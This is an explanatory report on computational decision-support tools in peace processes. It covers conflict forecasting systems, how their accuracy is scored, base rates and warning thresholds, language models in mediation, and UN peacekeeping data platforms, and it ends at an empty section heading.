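# Computational decision tools in conflict resolution and peacekeeping: uses, large-scale errors and safeguards

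## What these tools are and where they enter a peace process

Decision-support tools are programs that give a forecast, ranking, draft or recommendation to a person, who then makes the decision. In conflict resolution and peacekeeping, that person may be a mediator deciding which terms to propose, an officer choosing where to send a patrol, or a diplomat preparing for a meeting. Political scientists have built statistical forecasts of war and mathematical models of bargaining for decades. Programs that answer questions and draft documents in ordinary language reached the general public only at the end of 2022.

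The same techniques also serve other ends. IPIE's *Artificial Intelligence and Peacebuilding* (2025), a review that draws on more than 600 articles, lists monitoring conflict risks and supporting peace dialogues among the uses of AI in conflicts, alongside repression, surveillance of civilians and disinformation.

### Who acts, and at what stage

The parties to a conflict are the governments and armed groups that fight it, and only they can agree to stop. They negotiate when they talk directly. *Re-Programming Peace* (Mathen and Sharma, 2025) defines mediation as bringing in a neutral third party. According to United Nations guidance, reported in Verdict's *How AI can support peacebuilding efforts*, the mediator must also have the parties' consent and work towards an agreement that they all accept. A mediator may be a UN envoy, a state, a regional organisation or a private group. Mediators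 have no power to impose terms, and a party that distrusts their software can leave the talks.

A peacekeeping mission is a group of soldiers, police and civilians, usually sent by the United Nations to support a ceasefire or protect civilians. The UN Security Council authorises UN missions and sets their mandate, the list of tasks they may and must do. The Council has fifteen members, and any of the five permanent ones can veto a mission. A good forecast may therefore go to someone who has no power to act on it, or to a Council that cannot agree to act.

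| Stage | What people have to decide | What a tool might supply |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Whether a place needs attention before violence starts | The probability of violence, by district and month |
| Deployment | Whether to send a mission, and where to put its bases and patrols | A ranking of places by risk to civilians |
| Preparation | Whom to invite and which terms to try out | A map of factions and interests; a comparison of possible terms |
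| Talks | What to propose next, and in what words | Translations, summaries, draft clauses |
| Agreement | Whether to sign, and what to leave vague | Comparable clauses from earlier agreements |
| Monitoring | Whether a reported breach is real, and how to respond | Alerts from satellite images or incident reports |

Real peace processes seldom follow this list in order. Dialogue Action's *Peacebuilding & AI* (2025), which grew out of consultations with mediators, officials and technology companies, points out that mediation also happens during efforts to prevent a war, and that peacebuilding never fully stops. It cites research finding that peace agreements last seven years on average before a relapse into conflict. Monitoring an agreement is therefore also early warning of the next war. Early warning means notice that violence is likely at a particular place and time, given soon enough to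 act on.

Tools have entered at several of these points. UN missions use field systems to log incidents, and researchers have built a simulator for comparing the terms of a Ukraine peace agreement. ICIP's *Peace in the Digital Age* recounts how the United Nations used AI to summarise positions in its digital dialogues with Libyans.

### Three families of tool

**Statistical forecasts** use records of earlier cases to estimate how likely an event is or how large it will be. The builder collects data on past conditions, such as recent fighting or food prices, and on what happened next, fits a formula that links the two, and applies it to present conditions. The World Bank, for example, forecasts how many refugees will cross into Uganda from South Sudan and the Democratic Republic of Congo. According to Mint's *Singapore’s top diplomat has been talking about the uses of AI*, this may give governments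 and aid agencies more time to prepare housing, schools and health care. These forecasts assume that past patterns will continue, so if a border closes for the first time, the records contain no earlier closure from which to estimate the effect.

**Formal models of bargaining** start from assumptions about what each party wants and what it expects if talks fail. Their central quantity is the reservation value, the worst deal a party would accept rather than have no agreement. Suppose a government and an armed group must divide the revenue from an oilfield. The government would rather keep fighting than take less than 55 percent, and the group's minimum is 30. Any split that gives the group between 30 and 45 percent leaves both better off than war. If the group's real minimum is 50, no such split exists, and the mediator has to bring in something besides oil revenue.

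The arithmetic is not in dispute, but the inputs are mostly guesses because each side has good reason to hide the minimum it would accept. Dialogue Action makes the deeper objection that parties to an armed conflict rarely carry out a simple cost-benefit analysis, and that people keep fighting for causes even when outsiders can see a settlement that would benefit everyone. A modeller can reply that the model can include honour or fear as values like any other, but someone still has to choose the numbers.

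**Language models** are AI systems, trained on text, that answer questions and draft documents. Mint reports that the US State Department uses AI to translate documents and summarise information. A mediator might ask a language model for five wordings of a disarmament clause. These systems produce text that fits the patterns of their training material, so a false statement can be as fluent as a true one. General-purpose models also have no built-in way to favour the right kind of source. Dialogue Action warns that a question about a peace process may draw an answer based on business negotiations or divorce settlements, and suggests curated collections as a remedy. In Cyprus, for example, sixty years of negotiations have left records too unwieldy to use, and myths can grow up about what the sides once agreed. A searchable archive open to both sides would settle some of those disputes.

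Tools from different families can also work together. For example, a language model can turn a table of probabilities into a readable briefing. But it may replace "a 20 percent chance of fighting" with "tensions remain high", and the reader can no longer check the estimate against events.

### Informing, recommending and acting

How much harm an error can do depends partly on what the software is used for. A map that shows the probability of fighting in each district supplies information. A program that displays "move the patrol to the northern district" on a commander's screen recommends an action. A program that redirects a surveillance drone without anyone's approval takes the action itself, so it is not a decision-support tool as this report uses the term.

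In practice, information can easily become a recommendation. A list of the ten most dangerous districts contains no advice, but a mission with ten patrols will probably use it as a deployment plan and send no patrol to the eleventh.

The best-known example so far of software that bargains on its own is Cicero, an agent that researchers at Meta trained to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players make and break alliances. Dialogue Action describes Cicero as at least as good as many human players, and suggests this hints that people may one day send such agents to negotiate and keep only the final approval for themselves. But a civil war, unlike a board game, has no fixed rules and no agreed way to tell who won.

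### Five terms for judging a tool

In an invented country with 1,000 districts, 20 see an outbreak of violence in a given month. The *base rate*, the share of all cases in which an event happens, is therefore 2 percent. If a tool issues warnings for 50 districts and violence follows in 15 of them, the other 35 warnings are *false alarms*. The five outbreaks that no warning preceded are *missed outbreaks*.

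The tool was right about 960 of 1,000 districts, or 96 percent. A program that never issued a warning would have been right about 98 percent of them. A buyer therefore learns almost nothing about a tool for rare events from a claim of high accuracy alone, and should ask for separate figures on false alarms and missed outbreaks.

*Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. If a well-calibrated tool gives each of a hundred districts a 30 percent chance of violence, about thirty of them will see violence. A tool can be well calibrated and still not help a user choose where to send people, for example if it gives every district the same probability, equal to the overall rate of violence.

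*Automation bias* is a user's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. A duty officer who has seen a tool be right all winter may stop calling the field office to confirm. The Finnish peace organisation CMI (2025) counts over-reliance on algorithmic outputs among the significant risks of AI in peacebuilding. The danger is easy to overlook because, on paper, a person still makes every decision.

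### Who uses or tests them now

*AI and the Future of Mediation*, by Atalan, Jensen and Reynolds, reports on a workshop of more than 45 mediators and technology experts held by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, and the Doha Forum, a policy conference in Qatar. It describes mediation teams as often small and short of time and secure analytical support. The greatest pressure on them comes from the number and complexity of the actors in a conflict and from fragmented information. Mediators also have to notice when the room for agreement shifts, foresee who might wreck a deal, and design ways to verify compliance.

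The participants worried mainly about trust, confidentiality and misrepresentation. A mediator who puts one party's private concession into an insecure system may expose it to the other side, and a summary that misstates a position can make the mediator look partial. Atalan and colleagues conclude that AI should support work that the mediator controls. They recommend mediation-specific tests, training and operating rules for mediators, and starting with one narrow pilot of a tool that simulates scenarios. A workshop like this records what experienced people want and fear, but doesn't test whether any tool would meet their needs.

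Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, has built an assistant for himself. He described it to a conference of engineers in May 2026, in *Minister for Foreign Affairs Dr Vivian Balakrishnan's Speech at AI Engineer Singapore*. He was visiting twelve countries that month and had to meet hundreds of people, and he wanted facts about places and people wherever he was. The assistant runs on NanoClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to other software. He sends it typed or spoken messages through WhatsApp. It draws on a store of speeches, transcripts and other material that he selects himself. The store records how people, events and causes relate to one another, and he can search it by meaning as well as by keyword. The assistant also writes first drafts of speeches, including the one he gave at the conference.

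Balakrishnan addresses the security problem by loading only published material, so an intruder would find little beyond his phone number and summaries of foreign policy. Published documents can be enough to brief a minister, but they contain none of the private positions that a mediator most needs to track. The system runs on a two- or three-year-old Raspberry Pi, a very cheap small computer, and he told the audience that he had not dared to switch it off. He nevertheless insisted that "you can delegate work – you cannot delegate accountability". His account is one satisfied user's testimony after three months, and it includes no count of the errors he caught or missed.

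Parties to a conflict can also use these tools. TASS's *AI assists in preparing for talks* reports that Kirill Dmitriev, a Russian presidential envoy, told a Moscow conference that a user can ask AI for a draft diplomatic agreement and then ask how the draft could better reflect Russia's stance. Defence24's *Russia aims to become an AI superpower* adds that he urged users to check the results every time and did not say whether he had used AI to prepare actual negotiations. Mathen and Sharma warn that powerful actors may use AI tools to advance their own interests, and that trust in the peace process will suffer.

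### Relief for small teams, or a narrow role

The case for wider use of these tools starts with the state of mediation. For *Peacemaking in Trouble*, Waldman (2024) interviewed mediation professionals and discussed the state of the field with 72 other practitioners and experts. Most interviewees chose to talk about shortfalls, and he concludes that the field is in trouble. If a mediation team spends weeks reading reports, software that reads them faster should give the team more time with the parties. Transcend, an AI company that works on de-escalation, makes this argument. In WTOP News' *How AI is helping groups in conflict zones* (2026), its strategist Frank Aum claims that analysis that takes people days, weeks or months now goes very quickly, leaving experts to build trust and political will. Transcend has a commercial interest in this claim, and the article reports no comparison between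 the AI's analysis and analysis done by people.

Cost used to be a strong objection. When Google's chatbot was still called Bard, the peacebuilding organisation Conciliation Resources published an article predicting that expense would keep machines out of negotiations. The minister's cheap computer weakens that prediction for simple assistants, although he too thinks AI companies are in effect subsidising today's prices. The article's point about upkeep holds up better, because somebody has to keep adjusting and maintaining a tool after the novelty wears off, and a small team may have nobody to spare.

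Sceptics see a much smaller role for software. Sweden Abroad's *Tech-Enabled Peace, Ending Wars, and Winning the Peace* (2026) reports that participants at a 2026 forum in Bologna accepted that it can process information and identify risks, but insisted that it cannot replace political judgement, local expertise or trust-building. MAIA, a mediation tool, already works within tight limits of this kind. According to slides published by UNCITRAL (2026), the UN's trade-law commission, it uses only documents that the parties upload, deletes the data after five minutes of inactivity and takes no part in the sessions, and professionals check everything it produces.

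Both camps want people to keep making the decisions and building trust. They disagree about whether anyone can separate the analysis from the rest of a peace process without harming the relationships. Dialogue Action doubts it, because when two enemies explain their fears and red lines to each other, they exchange information and also begin to form the relationship on which any settlement will rest. A program that collected the same information in an afternoon would not build that relationship. Speed can also do damage if it tempts a mediator to propose terms that leaders cannot yet persuade their followers to accept. Mediators sometimes withhold information or tell only part of the truth to keep talks going, and people may find this less acceptable from a machine.

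The objection is strongest for tools used during talks and consultations, where the exchange is itself part of the peacemaking. It is much weaker for refugee forecasts and searchable archives, which do not replace conversation between enemies. The pressing concern with those tools is whether their output is correct.

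## Forecasting where violence will break out

Forecasts of violence are easier to check than most other outputs of decision-support tools, because within a few months it is clear whether the fighting happened. Forecasts from three systems are public. The Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) and Uppsala University run VIEWS, the Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System. ACLED, an organisation that records political violence around the world, runs CAST, its Conflict Alert System. The economists Hannes Mueller and Christopher Rauh produce Conflict Forecast, which relies heavily on newspaper text.

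### From event records to a published forecast

Anyone building a forecasting system must first choose which event to predict. PRIO's *VIEWS* forecasts deaths in state-based conflict, meaning fighting in which at least one side is a government. ACLED's *CAST methodology* describes forecasts of the number of battles, explosions and attacks on civilians. A skirmish between two militias in which nobody dies counts as a battle for CAST but adds nothing to the VIEWS total. Mueller and Rauh (2021) try to predict outbreaks in *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention*, defining an outbreak as a month with any death from armed conflict after a month with none.

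The builder also chooses an area and a horizon, which is how far ahead the forecast reaches.

| | VIEWS | CAST | Conflict Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | Deaths in conflicts that involve a state | Battles, explosions and attacks on civilians | Risk of an outbreak; number of deaths |
| Smallest area | Grid cell | Province | Grid cell |
| Horizon | 1 to 36 months | Six periods of four weeks | 1, 3 or 12 months |
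| Main inputs | Conflict history and many social and geographic measures | ACLED's event records, population, infant mortality, political institutions | Conflict history and news topics |
| Method | Several models combined | Decision trees, each correcting the last | Average of many decision trees |

These choices largely determine the base rate. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2024) describes data in which no deaths appear in 87 percent of monthly records for countries and 99 percent of those for grid cells, which are squares about 55 kilometres wide at the equator. Violence is more likely to occur over a longer period. *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (2025), which presents a newer forecasting model, counts deaths over the twelve months to July 2025 and finds at least one in 40 percent of countries and 8.9 percent of the cells it covers. Two tools' success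 rates are therefore comparable only if both forecast the same event over the same area and period.

VIEWS takes its death counts from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program, whose staff compile them mostly from news reports. CAST starts from ACLED's database and adds signs that might precede violence, such as fighting in neighbouring provinces, the number of active armed groups, and recent ceasefires or peace talks. Conflict Forecast's entry in a 2024 contest used each country's history of violence and 15 topics that a program had extracted from more than six million newspaper articles. The program groups words that tend to appear together, so nobody has to decide beforehand which words indicate danger.

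CAST and Conflict Forecast are both trained to link past conditions to later violence with decision trees, which are sequences of yes-or-no questions. Mueller and Rauh print a simplified tree whose first question is whether newspapers have recently written little about a country's international relations. If they have written little, the probability of an outbreak in the next month is 4.1 percent; otherwise it is 1.9 percent. Further questions divide each group again. The full model averages 400 such trees, each up to eight questions deep.

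VIEWS combines many separate models. In the original design, described in the article *ViEWS*, each model covers one theme from research on the causes of war. The UN's commission for Western Asia (ESCWA) offers a tool based on VIEWS, and its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* compares the method to the wisdom of a crowd. ESCWA also tells users that the tool complements rather than replaces the qualitative assessments that the UN and governments already make.

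A fair test of a forecasting model uses only months that come after the training data. Mueller and Rauh trained their model on data up to January 2005 and forecast February. They then added February's news and violence, retrained the model and forecast March, and repeated this each month until August 2020. If they had picked test months at random, they could have trained the model on data from a war in 2015 and then tested it on the war's beginnings in 2014.

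CAST gives an expected number of events, with high and low scenarios that ACLED derives from the model's past errors in the same place. If the true count for a province was between 5 below and 12 above the forecast in 95 percent of past periods, a new forecast of 20 events gets a range of 15 to 32. ACLED updates the forecasts every week and publishes the accuracy of earlier ones beside them. A range based on past errors will still be too narrow if a province enters a kind of war it has never had.

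### The 2023/24 prediction challenge

Comparisons between forecasting models mean little if each builder picks their own test, so the VIEWS team invited researchers to all forecast the monthly number of deaths in state-based conflict from the same data. Thirteen teams entered 24 models, or 23 by the count in PRIO's announcement. They forecast each year from 2018 to 2023 as if they did not know the outcome. They also forecast July 2024 to June 2025, before the outcome could be known, using data that ended in April 2024.

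The organisers wanted a range of outcomes with a probability for each, because a single best guess is of little use for early warning. In most places the most likely number of deaths is zero, but a user also needs to know whether there is a 1 percent chance of 120 deaths. Each team could submit up to 1,000 simulated death tolls for every place and month. If 50 of the 1,000 were above 100, the team was forecasting a 5 percent chance of more than 100 deaths.

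The main scoring rule is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). For every possible death toll x, the scorer takes the probability that the forecast gave to a toll of x or lower. From this the scorer subtracts 1 if the true toll was x or lower and 0 if it was higher, squares the difference, and adds up the results. If F(x) is the forecast probability and y is the true toll:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1[x ≥ y])² dx

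A perfect forecast scores 0, and higher scores are worse. If a forecaster gives a district an 80 percent chance of no deaths and a 20 percent chance of ten deaths, the score is 10 × 0.2² = 0.4 if nobody dies and 10 × 0.8² = 6.4 if ten people do. A forecaster who always predicts no deaths scores 0 in the first case and 10 in the second. Over many districts where the true risk is 20 percent, the first forecaster averages 1.6 and the second 2.0. Where the true risk is 1 percent, a forecast that states that risk averages 0.099, and a forecast of no deaths averages 0.100. When violence is rare, a program that always predicts peace is therefore very hard to beat by a noticeable margin.

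The organisers added two secondary scores. The ignorance score depends only on the probability the forecast gave to the band containing the true toll, such as 11 to 25 deaths. The interval score adds the width of the forecaster's 90 percent range to a penalty for any outcome outside it, so a forecaster cannot do well just by giving very wide ranges.

Simple rules serve as benchmarks for forecasting models. At country level, always predicting zero deaths averaged 56.84 on the CRPS over the six years. A rule that used each country's last 12 monthly death tolls as the range of possible futures averaged 49.36, about 13 percent better. Repeating the last known month, with a little added uncertainty, averaged 158.16, mainly because of a very poor score in 2023. That rule carries one exceptionally bloody month forward through the whole following year. In 2022, the year of Russia's full-scale invasion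 of Ukraine, the best simple rule gave every country the same forecast, drawn from 20 years of global records.

The strongest published evidence on an entrant is self-reported. *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that uses one model to estimate whether anyone will die in a grid cell and another to estimate how many. The main version beat the best simple rule on the CRPS in each of the six test years, by 10 percent in 2018 but by only about 0.3 percent in 2022. The paper also reports that the team's models ranked first among the grid-cell entries in the VIEWS team's evaluation of the 2024–25 forecasts.

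These margins look tiny partly because of the score itself. Across the six years, the main model's yearly CRPS had a correlation of 0.99998 with the total number of deaths, so a bad score may reflect a very violent year rather than a bad model. A simulation by Mittermaier and colleagues also suggested that small differences in this score can reflect sizable differences in forecast quality. Their models clearly beat the simple rules in countries and years with some violence, but the simple rules ranked higher in countries without any. The models offer a modest improvement to a user who already knows where the wars are.

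### Newer models and language models

*The geometry of conflict* (2026) tries to make the forecasts sharper with a version of ShapeFinder, a method that finds past patterns of deaths resembling the present one and averages what followed them. On the border between Kenya and Somalia in the first half of 2023, VIEWS predicted more than seven deaths in 19 grid cells and ShapeFinder did so in 8. The true number was 7. The VIEWS forecast looked like a blurred copy of the previous year's violence. The difference would matter to a mission that can reach only eight places. However, this is a single case that the method's developers selected, and predicting close to the right number of cells does not show that they were the right cells.

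Users can also ask a language model for a forecast. *Do Large Language Models Know Conflict?* (2025) tests whether models can forecast conflict from their training alone or need recent reports. The models classified the coming period as escalation, de-escalation, stable conflict or peace, and estimated the number of deaths. Retrieved reports improved both the average performance across the classes and the estimates of deaths, particularly for monthly forecasts. The quality of the reports therefore matters as well as the choice of model.

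Tests of language models on past wars have an extra weakness, because the training text may contain the outcome. ForecastBench, an ongoing test described by the research organisation Epoch AI, avoids this by asking only about events that have not yet happened. Some of its questions come from ACLED's data, and others cover subjects such as share prices. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of such contests, concludes that AI systems now forecast better than the general public but worse than the best human forecasters. That ranking covers many subjects, so a model could rank well and still be poor at predicting a new insurgency.

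### New outbreaks in peaceful places

According to PRIO, the VIEWS forecast for 2026 predicts the most battle deaths in Ukraine, Palestine/Israel, Sudan, Pakistan and Nigeria. All five already had wars or insurgencies, so a regular newspaper reader could have named most of them. Early warning matters more where people do not expect violence, but forecasts are much less accurate there.

Mueller and Rauh used monthly data on more than 190 countries to measure how the risk of conflict changes with time since the last fighting. Just after a conflict stops, the risk that it resumes in the next month is close to 40 percent. Almost 90 percent of outbreaks occur within two years of earlier fighting. After two years of peace, the monthly risk is about 0.5 percent, and after ten years it is about 0.2 percent. They call forecasting outbreaks after ten peaceful years the hard problem.

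They judged their models by AUC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen month before an outbreak than to a randomly chosen month before continued peace. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Information in the model | AUC, all outbreaks | AUC, after ten peaceful years |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict history alone | 0.92 | 0.53 |
| News text alone | 0.84 | 0.79 |
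| Both | 0.92 | 0.79 |

Conflict history predicts outbreaks so well on the full set because most outbreaks follow recent violence. For countries with ten years of peace, it is little better than guessing, since countries with no recent deaths all look much the same. News coverage still helps distinguish them to some extent. Newspapers wrote almost twice as much about terrorism before these outbreaks as in peaceful months, and less about trade and the economy. The result rests on few cases, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the combined model runs from 0.71 to 0.86.

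Mueller and Rauh added the prices of 60 commodities, and separately child mortality, political institutions and wars in neighbouring countries, but neither set consistently improved the forecasts. Poverty and weak institutions may make war more likely, but they change slowly, so they can help identify a vulnerable country but not the month when war will start. Mittermaier and colleagues' forecasts were also better at predicting where violence would occur than when. For one cell in Cameroon, near the Nigerian border, their model gave less than a 1 percent chance of any deaths, but a significant number of people died.

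Mueller and Rauh argue that forecasters should cover peaceful countries as well as existing wars, because a country that has one outbreak of violence is likely to have more, and preventing the first may save it from years of repeated violence. On this view, a weak forecast for a peaceful country can be more useful than a strong one for a country at war, depending on how many false warnings the user can tolerate.

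### Violence that nobody reports

All these tests treat the event records as the truth. Most records are based on news reports, so they include violence only if news of it gets out and an editor chooses to publish it. Mittermaier and colleagues cite evidence that the details of recorded events are reasonably accurate. It is far harder to establish how much violence goes unrecorded, and the share probably varies greatly from place to place.

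Gaps in reporting can hide a forecasting model's errors. If an armed group destroys the phone masts in a remote district and goes on raiding villages, reports may stop and the database will show no violence. A model trained on this record learns that the conditions before the raids led to peace. If it then forecasts no deaths, the forecast is scored as correct because the test data have the same gap. Recorded violence can also rise when reporters arrive in a neglected region, even if the real level has not changed.

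News-based forecasts are vulnerable to gaps in news coverage. Mueller and Rauh drew on the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post*, the *Economist* and two services that collect regional news, and kept articles that named a country or its capital in the title or first paragraph. If these sources seldom cover a country, the model has fewer warning signs, and the death counts may also miss smaller clashes there. UN missions keep their own incident logs, but only where they have people to report. Before relying on a forecast of low risk, a user should ask whether anyone in the district could have reported trouble.

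### Why most warnings can be false

A tool's detection rate is a poor guide to how far to trust a single warning. In this example, the invented country described earlier has 1,000 districts, and 10 of them have an outbreak each month. A tool that detects 80 percent of the outbreaks correctly warns of 8 and misses 2. It also issues false alarms for 5 percent of the 990 peaceful districts, or 49.5 on average. About 14 percent of its roughly 58 monthly warnings are therefore correct.

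A warning is useful because it raises the estimated chance of violence in a district from 1 percent to 14 percent. Without a warning, the chance falls to about 0.2 percent. An officer who knows that the tool detects 80 percent of outbreaks may wrongly assume that a warning means an 80 percent chance of violence.

Changing only the number of outbreaks shows why the same tool can seem excellent in a war zone and useless elsewhere.

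| Outbreaks per 1,000 districts | Correct warnings | False alarms | Share of warnings that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 320 | 30 | 91% |
| 10 | 8 | 49.5 | 14% |
| 2 | 1.6 | 49.9 | 3% |

The first and last rows use roughly the monthly risks that Mueller and Rauh found just after a conflict and after ten years of peace. The last row probably overstates performance, because an AUC of 0.79 indicates a weaker tool than one that detects 80 percent of outbreaks with 5 percent false alarms. A seller who tests a product mainly on countries at war can truthfully claim that nine in ten warnings come true, but a buyer in a peaceful region will see a much smaller share come true.

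### Where to set the warning threshold

Most tools produce a probability, and someone has to decide how high it must be before it triggers a warning. A low threshold catches more outbreaks and raises more false alarms. The right level depends on what each error costs. Let A be the cost of a false alarm, M the cost of a missed outbreak, and p the probability of violence. Staying silent has an expected cost of p × M, and warning has an expected cost of (1 − p) × A. Warning is the cheaper choice when

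p > A / (A + M)

If a missed outbreak does 19 times as much harm as a false alarm, the threshold for issuing a warning is a 5 percent probability of violence. If the two do equal harm, it is 50 percent. These thresholds work only if the probabilities are well calibrated, since a tool that overstates the risk will trigger too many warnings.

Counting errors can also help in choosing a setting. In the invented country, the existing setting misses 2 outbreaks and raises 49.5 false alarms. Suppose a stricter setting misses 5 outbreaks but raises false alarms in only 1 percent of peaceful districts, or 9.9 false alarms. The stricter setting avoids about 40 false alarms but misses 3 more outbreaks, so the existing setting is better if one missed outbreak is worse than about 13 false alarms.

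The level of forecast risk that justifies acting depends on the response. A 2 percent risk of violence may justify a phone call to the field office, since a false alarm takes up ten minutes. Evacuating a town at the same level of risk would uproot people needlessly 49 times in 50. The threshold for moving patrols lies between those for a phone call and an evacuation.

The response must also have some chance of working. Suppose acting costs 1 unit and an outbreak costs 100. Acting is then worthwhile above a risk of 1 percent if it always prevents the outbreak, but only above 4 percent if it succeeds one time in four. Mueller and Rauh include the chance of success in their model of a decision-maker who wants to minimise the total cost of conflict and intervention. When prevention works badly or the forecasts are imprecise, the best policy in the model is to intervene less often and focus on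 the places with the highest risk.

Any warning threshold implies a judgement about how bad a missed outbreak is compared with a false alarm, even if many people understandably object to putting a value on a massacre. An office that warns only above 50 percent has in effect decided that a missed outbreak is no worse than a false alarm. The people who choose the threshold seldom suffer the consequences of both errors. An official may face awkward questions about an unnecessary deployment, while villagers suffer most from an attack that nobody expected. Repeated false alarms also do harm, because staff who have answered fifty of them may ignore the next warning. The people responsible for the response should therefore set the threshold, with advice from those at risk, rather than leave it to a software supplier.

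### When a warning prevents the violence

Suppose a tool gives a district a 40 percent chance of fighting, a mediator visits, and the local leaders agree to keep their men at home. No fighting follows, and the records show the same result for this success as they would for a false alarm.

Successful prevention can make a forecasting tool look much less accurate. Of the 58 warnings in the invented country, 8 precede real outbreaks if nobody acts. If officials respond to all 58 warnings and prevent half of those outbreaks, only 4 warnings appear correct. The apparent success rate drops from 14 percent to 7 percent, although the tool has not changed and four districts have escaped violence. A manager who looked only at that rate might cancel a programme that was helping to prevent violence.

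Retraining a model on cases where violence was prevented can make its forecasts worse. If a mediator's visit keeps the peace, the new data usually include the dangerous conditions and the peace that followed, but not the visit. The model may then learn that the conditions are harmless and give a lower risk the next time they occur, when a mediator may not come. A response can also make a forecast appear to have been right, as when a government reacts to a warning by sending soldiers who provoke a clash.

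An organisation can excuse a bad forecast by claiming that its warning prevented the violence. To distinguish bad forecasts from successful prevention, it needs a dated record of each probability, who received it, what they did and what happened afterwards. It can then compare similar districts with and without a response. This comparison is imperfect because officials usually respond first where they see the greatest danger, and withholding help from a threatened town to improve the data would be unethical. Before a tool enters service, an organisation can measure its accuracy more cleanly through shadow use, which means recording forecasts without acting on them. After that, the most informative cases may be those where chance prevented a response, such as when a warning arrived while floods had closed the only road.

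## Placing peacekeepers and monitoring a ceasefire

UN peacekeeping missions run several data systems, most of which help staff record and view past events. Commanders must still decide where to send the next patrol, and ceasefire monitors what to report about an explosion at night, and errors in the data cause harm by affecting these decisions.

### The systems missions run now

| System | What goes in | What staff get from it | Status |
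|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | Incidents logged by mission staff | A shared record, maps and charts | In use in almost all missions by 2023 |
| Unite Aware | SAGE records, patrol data, maps, some cameras | Patrol planning and a common view of events | Running in three missions; four more planned for 2026 |
| CPAS | Data on a mission's activities | Reviews of progress on the mandate | In use in all missions |
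| Unite Wave | Radio broadcasts | Transcripts, translations and analysis | In use in three missions |
| MAIE | Social media and radio | Maps of suspicious accounts and harmful narratives | In use in three missions; links to other systems planned |

SAGE, the Situational Awareness Geospatial Enterprise, is a database of armed clashes, troop movements, demonstrations, tension between communities and attacks on peacekeepers. According to *New Technologies and the Protection of Civilians in UN Peace Operations* (Sarfati, 2023), UN missions began adopting it in 2015, and by 2023 only those in Western Sahara and Lebanon were not using it. Staff build charts from the records. The mission in Mali, which closed in 2023, used its charts to check whether incidents involving civilians were linked to troop rotations, and found no link.

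The charts depend on the data staff enter. Sarfati found that missions often had no standard definitions of a civilian, a type of incident or a type of perpetrator. If the police would log a raid as banditry and the human rights team would log it as an attack on civilians, the monthly total of attacks on civilians depends on which team records it. In the Democratic Republic of Congo (DRC), staff logged hundreds of incidents a day, and one officer managed the data. A committee in Mali checked reported incidents jointly, but this took a lot of time.

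Unite Aware combines SAGE with patrol plans, maps and dashboards. Users can plan patrols and follow them in real time, according to the United Nations' *Strategy for the Digital Transformation of UN Peacekeeping*. A United Nations project summary describes the platform as established in Cyprus, where it can use cameras in the buffer zone that divides the island. In South Sudan the work centres on patrol planning, and in the Central African Republic the platform is still being implemented. The United Nations' *Enhancing Situational Awareness in UN Peacekeeping (Phase 2)* sets out a plan to extend it in 2026 to the DRC and to three observer missions in the Middle East and South Asia.

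The United Nations calls the first trial of Unite Aware, in the Central African Republic in 2018–2019, successful, but Sarfati reports that poor training, a lack of dedicated resources and too little thought about maintenance made it hard for staff to fit the platform into their work. An official told her, "Unite Aware is a technical platform. It's not a capability." The UN says the later project greatly improved awareness of events, but gives no figures for attacks prevented or response times shortened.

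Mission leaders use the Comprehensive Planning and Performance Assessment System (CPAS) to find activities that achieve little and move staff to others. Its reviews can lead a mission to drop a failing programme, but they are too slow to guide daily patrols. The United Nations' *8th Progress Report* (2026) records that every mission uses CPAS and that eight assessed their impact with it between May and October 2025.

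Unite Wave transcribes, translates and analyses radio broadcasts in several languages. It supports missions in the Central African Republic, the DRC and Lebanon, according to Challenges Forum's *Leveraging new technologies to enhance effectiveness and efficiency of peace operations* (2025). Radio matters because it reaches people who are not online. The UN's own station in the DRC, Radio Okapi, has an estimated 25 million listeners and 2 million online users.

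Stellenbosch University's *Using machine learning to support humanitarian development and relief efforts* describes an earlier UN pilot in which software recorded radio broadcasts continuously, removed most of the music, produced several possible transcripts of the speech and searched them for chosen words. Human analysts listened to each match and could discard irrelevant ones, but they never heard threats that the software had failed to transcribe. Such misses are more likely in the many African languages and dialects that, as Sarfati points out, have too little digital text for effective analysis.

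The Monitoring and Analysis of the Information Environment (MAIE) platform searches social media and radio for harmful narratives. According to ITU's *United Nations Secretariat*, an entry in a catalogue of UN work on AI, MAIE maps networks of accounts and marks those that seem automated or coordinated. Analysts then write reports for the mission. The entry says MAIE has informed operations in Mali and the DRC. Links from MAIE to Unite Aware and CPAS are planned but not yet in place, so an analyst who finds a dangerous rumour has to alert patrol planners some other way.

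### What the Darfur records offered

None of the UN's descriptions of these systems includes a tested forecast of where the next attack will occur. *Predictive Peacekeeping* (Duursma and Karlsrud, 2019) examined whether missions could produce one from their own records. It used interviews in New York, Mali and Sudan, and data from Darfur's Joint Mission Analysis Centre, which assessed threats for the mission's leaders. It concluded that systematic analysis could help leaders decide where to deploy troops to protect civilians, where to concentrate prevention and how to avert threats to the mission.

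An analyst could build such a forecast with the same methods as VIEWS or CAST, using weekly counts of each kind of incident in each district. UN records have an advantage over the news-based data behind most public forecasts because they include troop movements, abductions, hijackings and reports of rising tension, many of which no newspaper would print.

Four years later, Sarfati was more doubtful, concluding that the data missions then held did not allow prediction and could at best support analysis of past events and general trends. The two assessments are compatible, because Duursma and Karlsrud argued for something the UN could build, while Sarfati described the data staff had at the time. A mission that wants forecasts must therefore first get its sections to record the same event in the same way.

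Most early-warning tools in peacekeeping missions still consist of judgements by groups of experts. In *Predict and prevent*, Duursma and Karlsrud argue that data analysis should supplement these judgements, but warn that relying heavily on it could erode staff's knowledge of local conditions. They stress the value of community liaison assistants, local recruits who collect information about threats from village security committees. An assistant may know, for example, that two families have just settled a feud, which an incident form may have no field to record.

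### Why a warning may lead to no patrol

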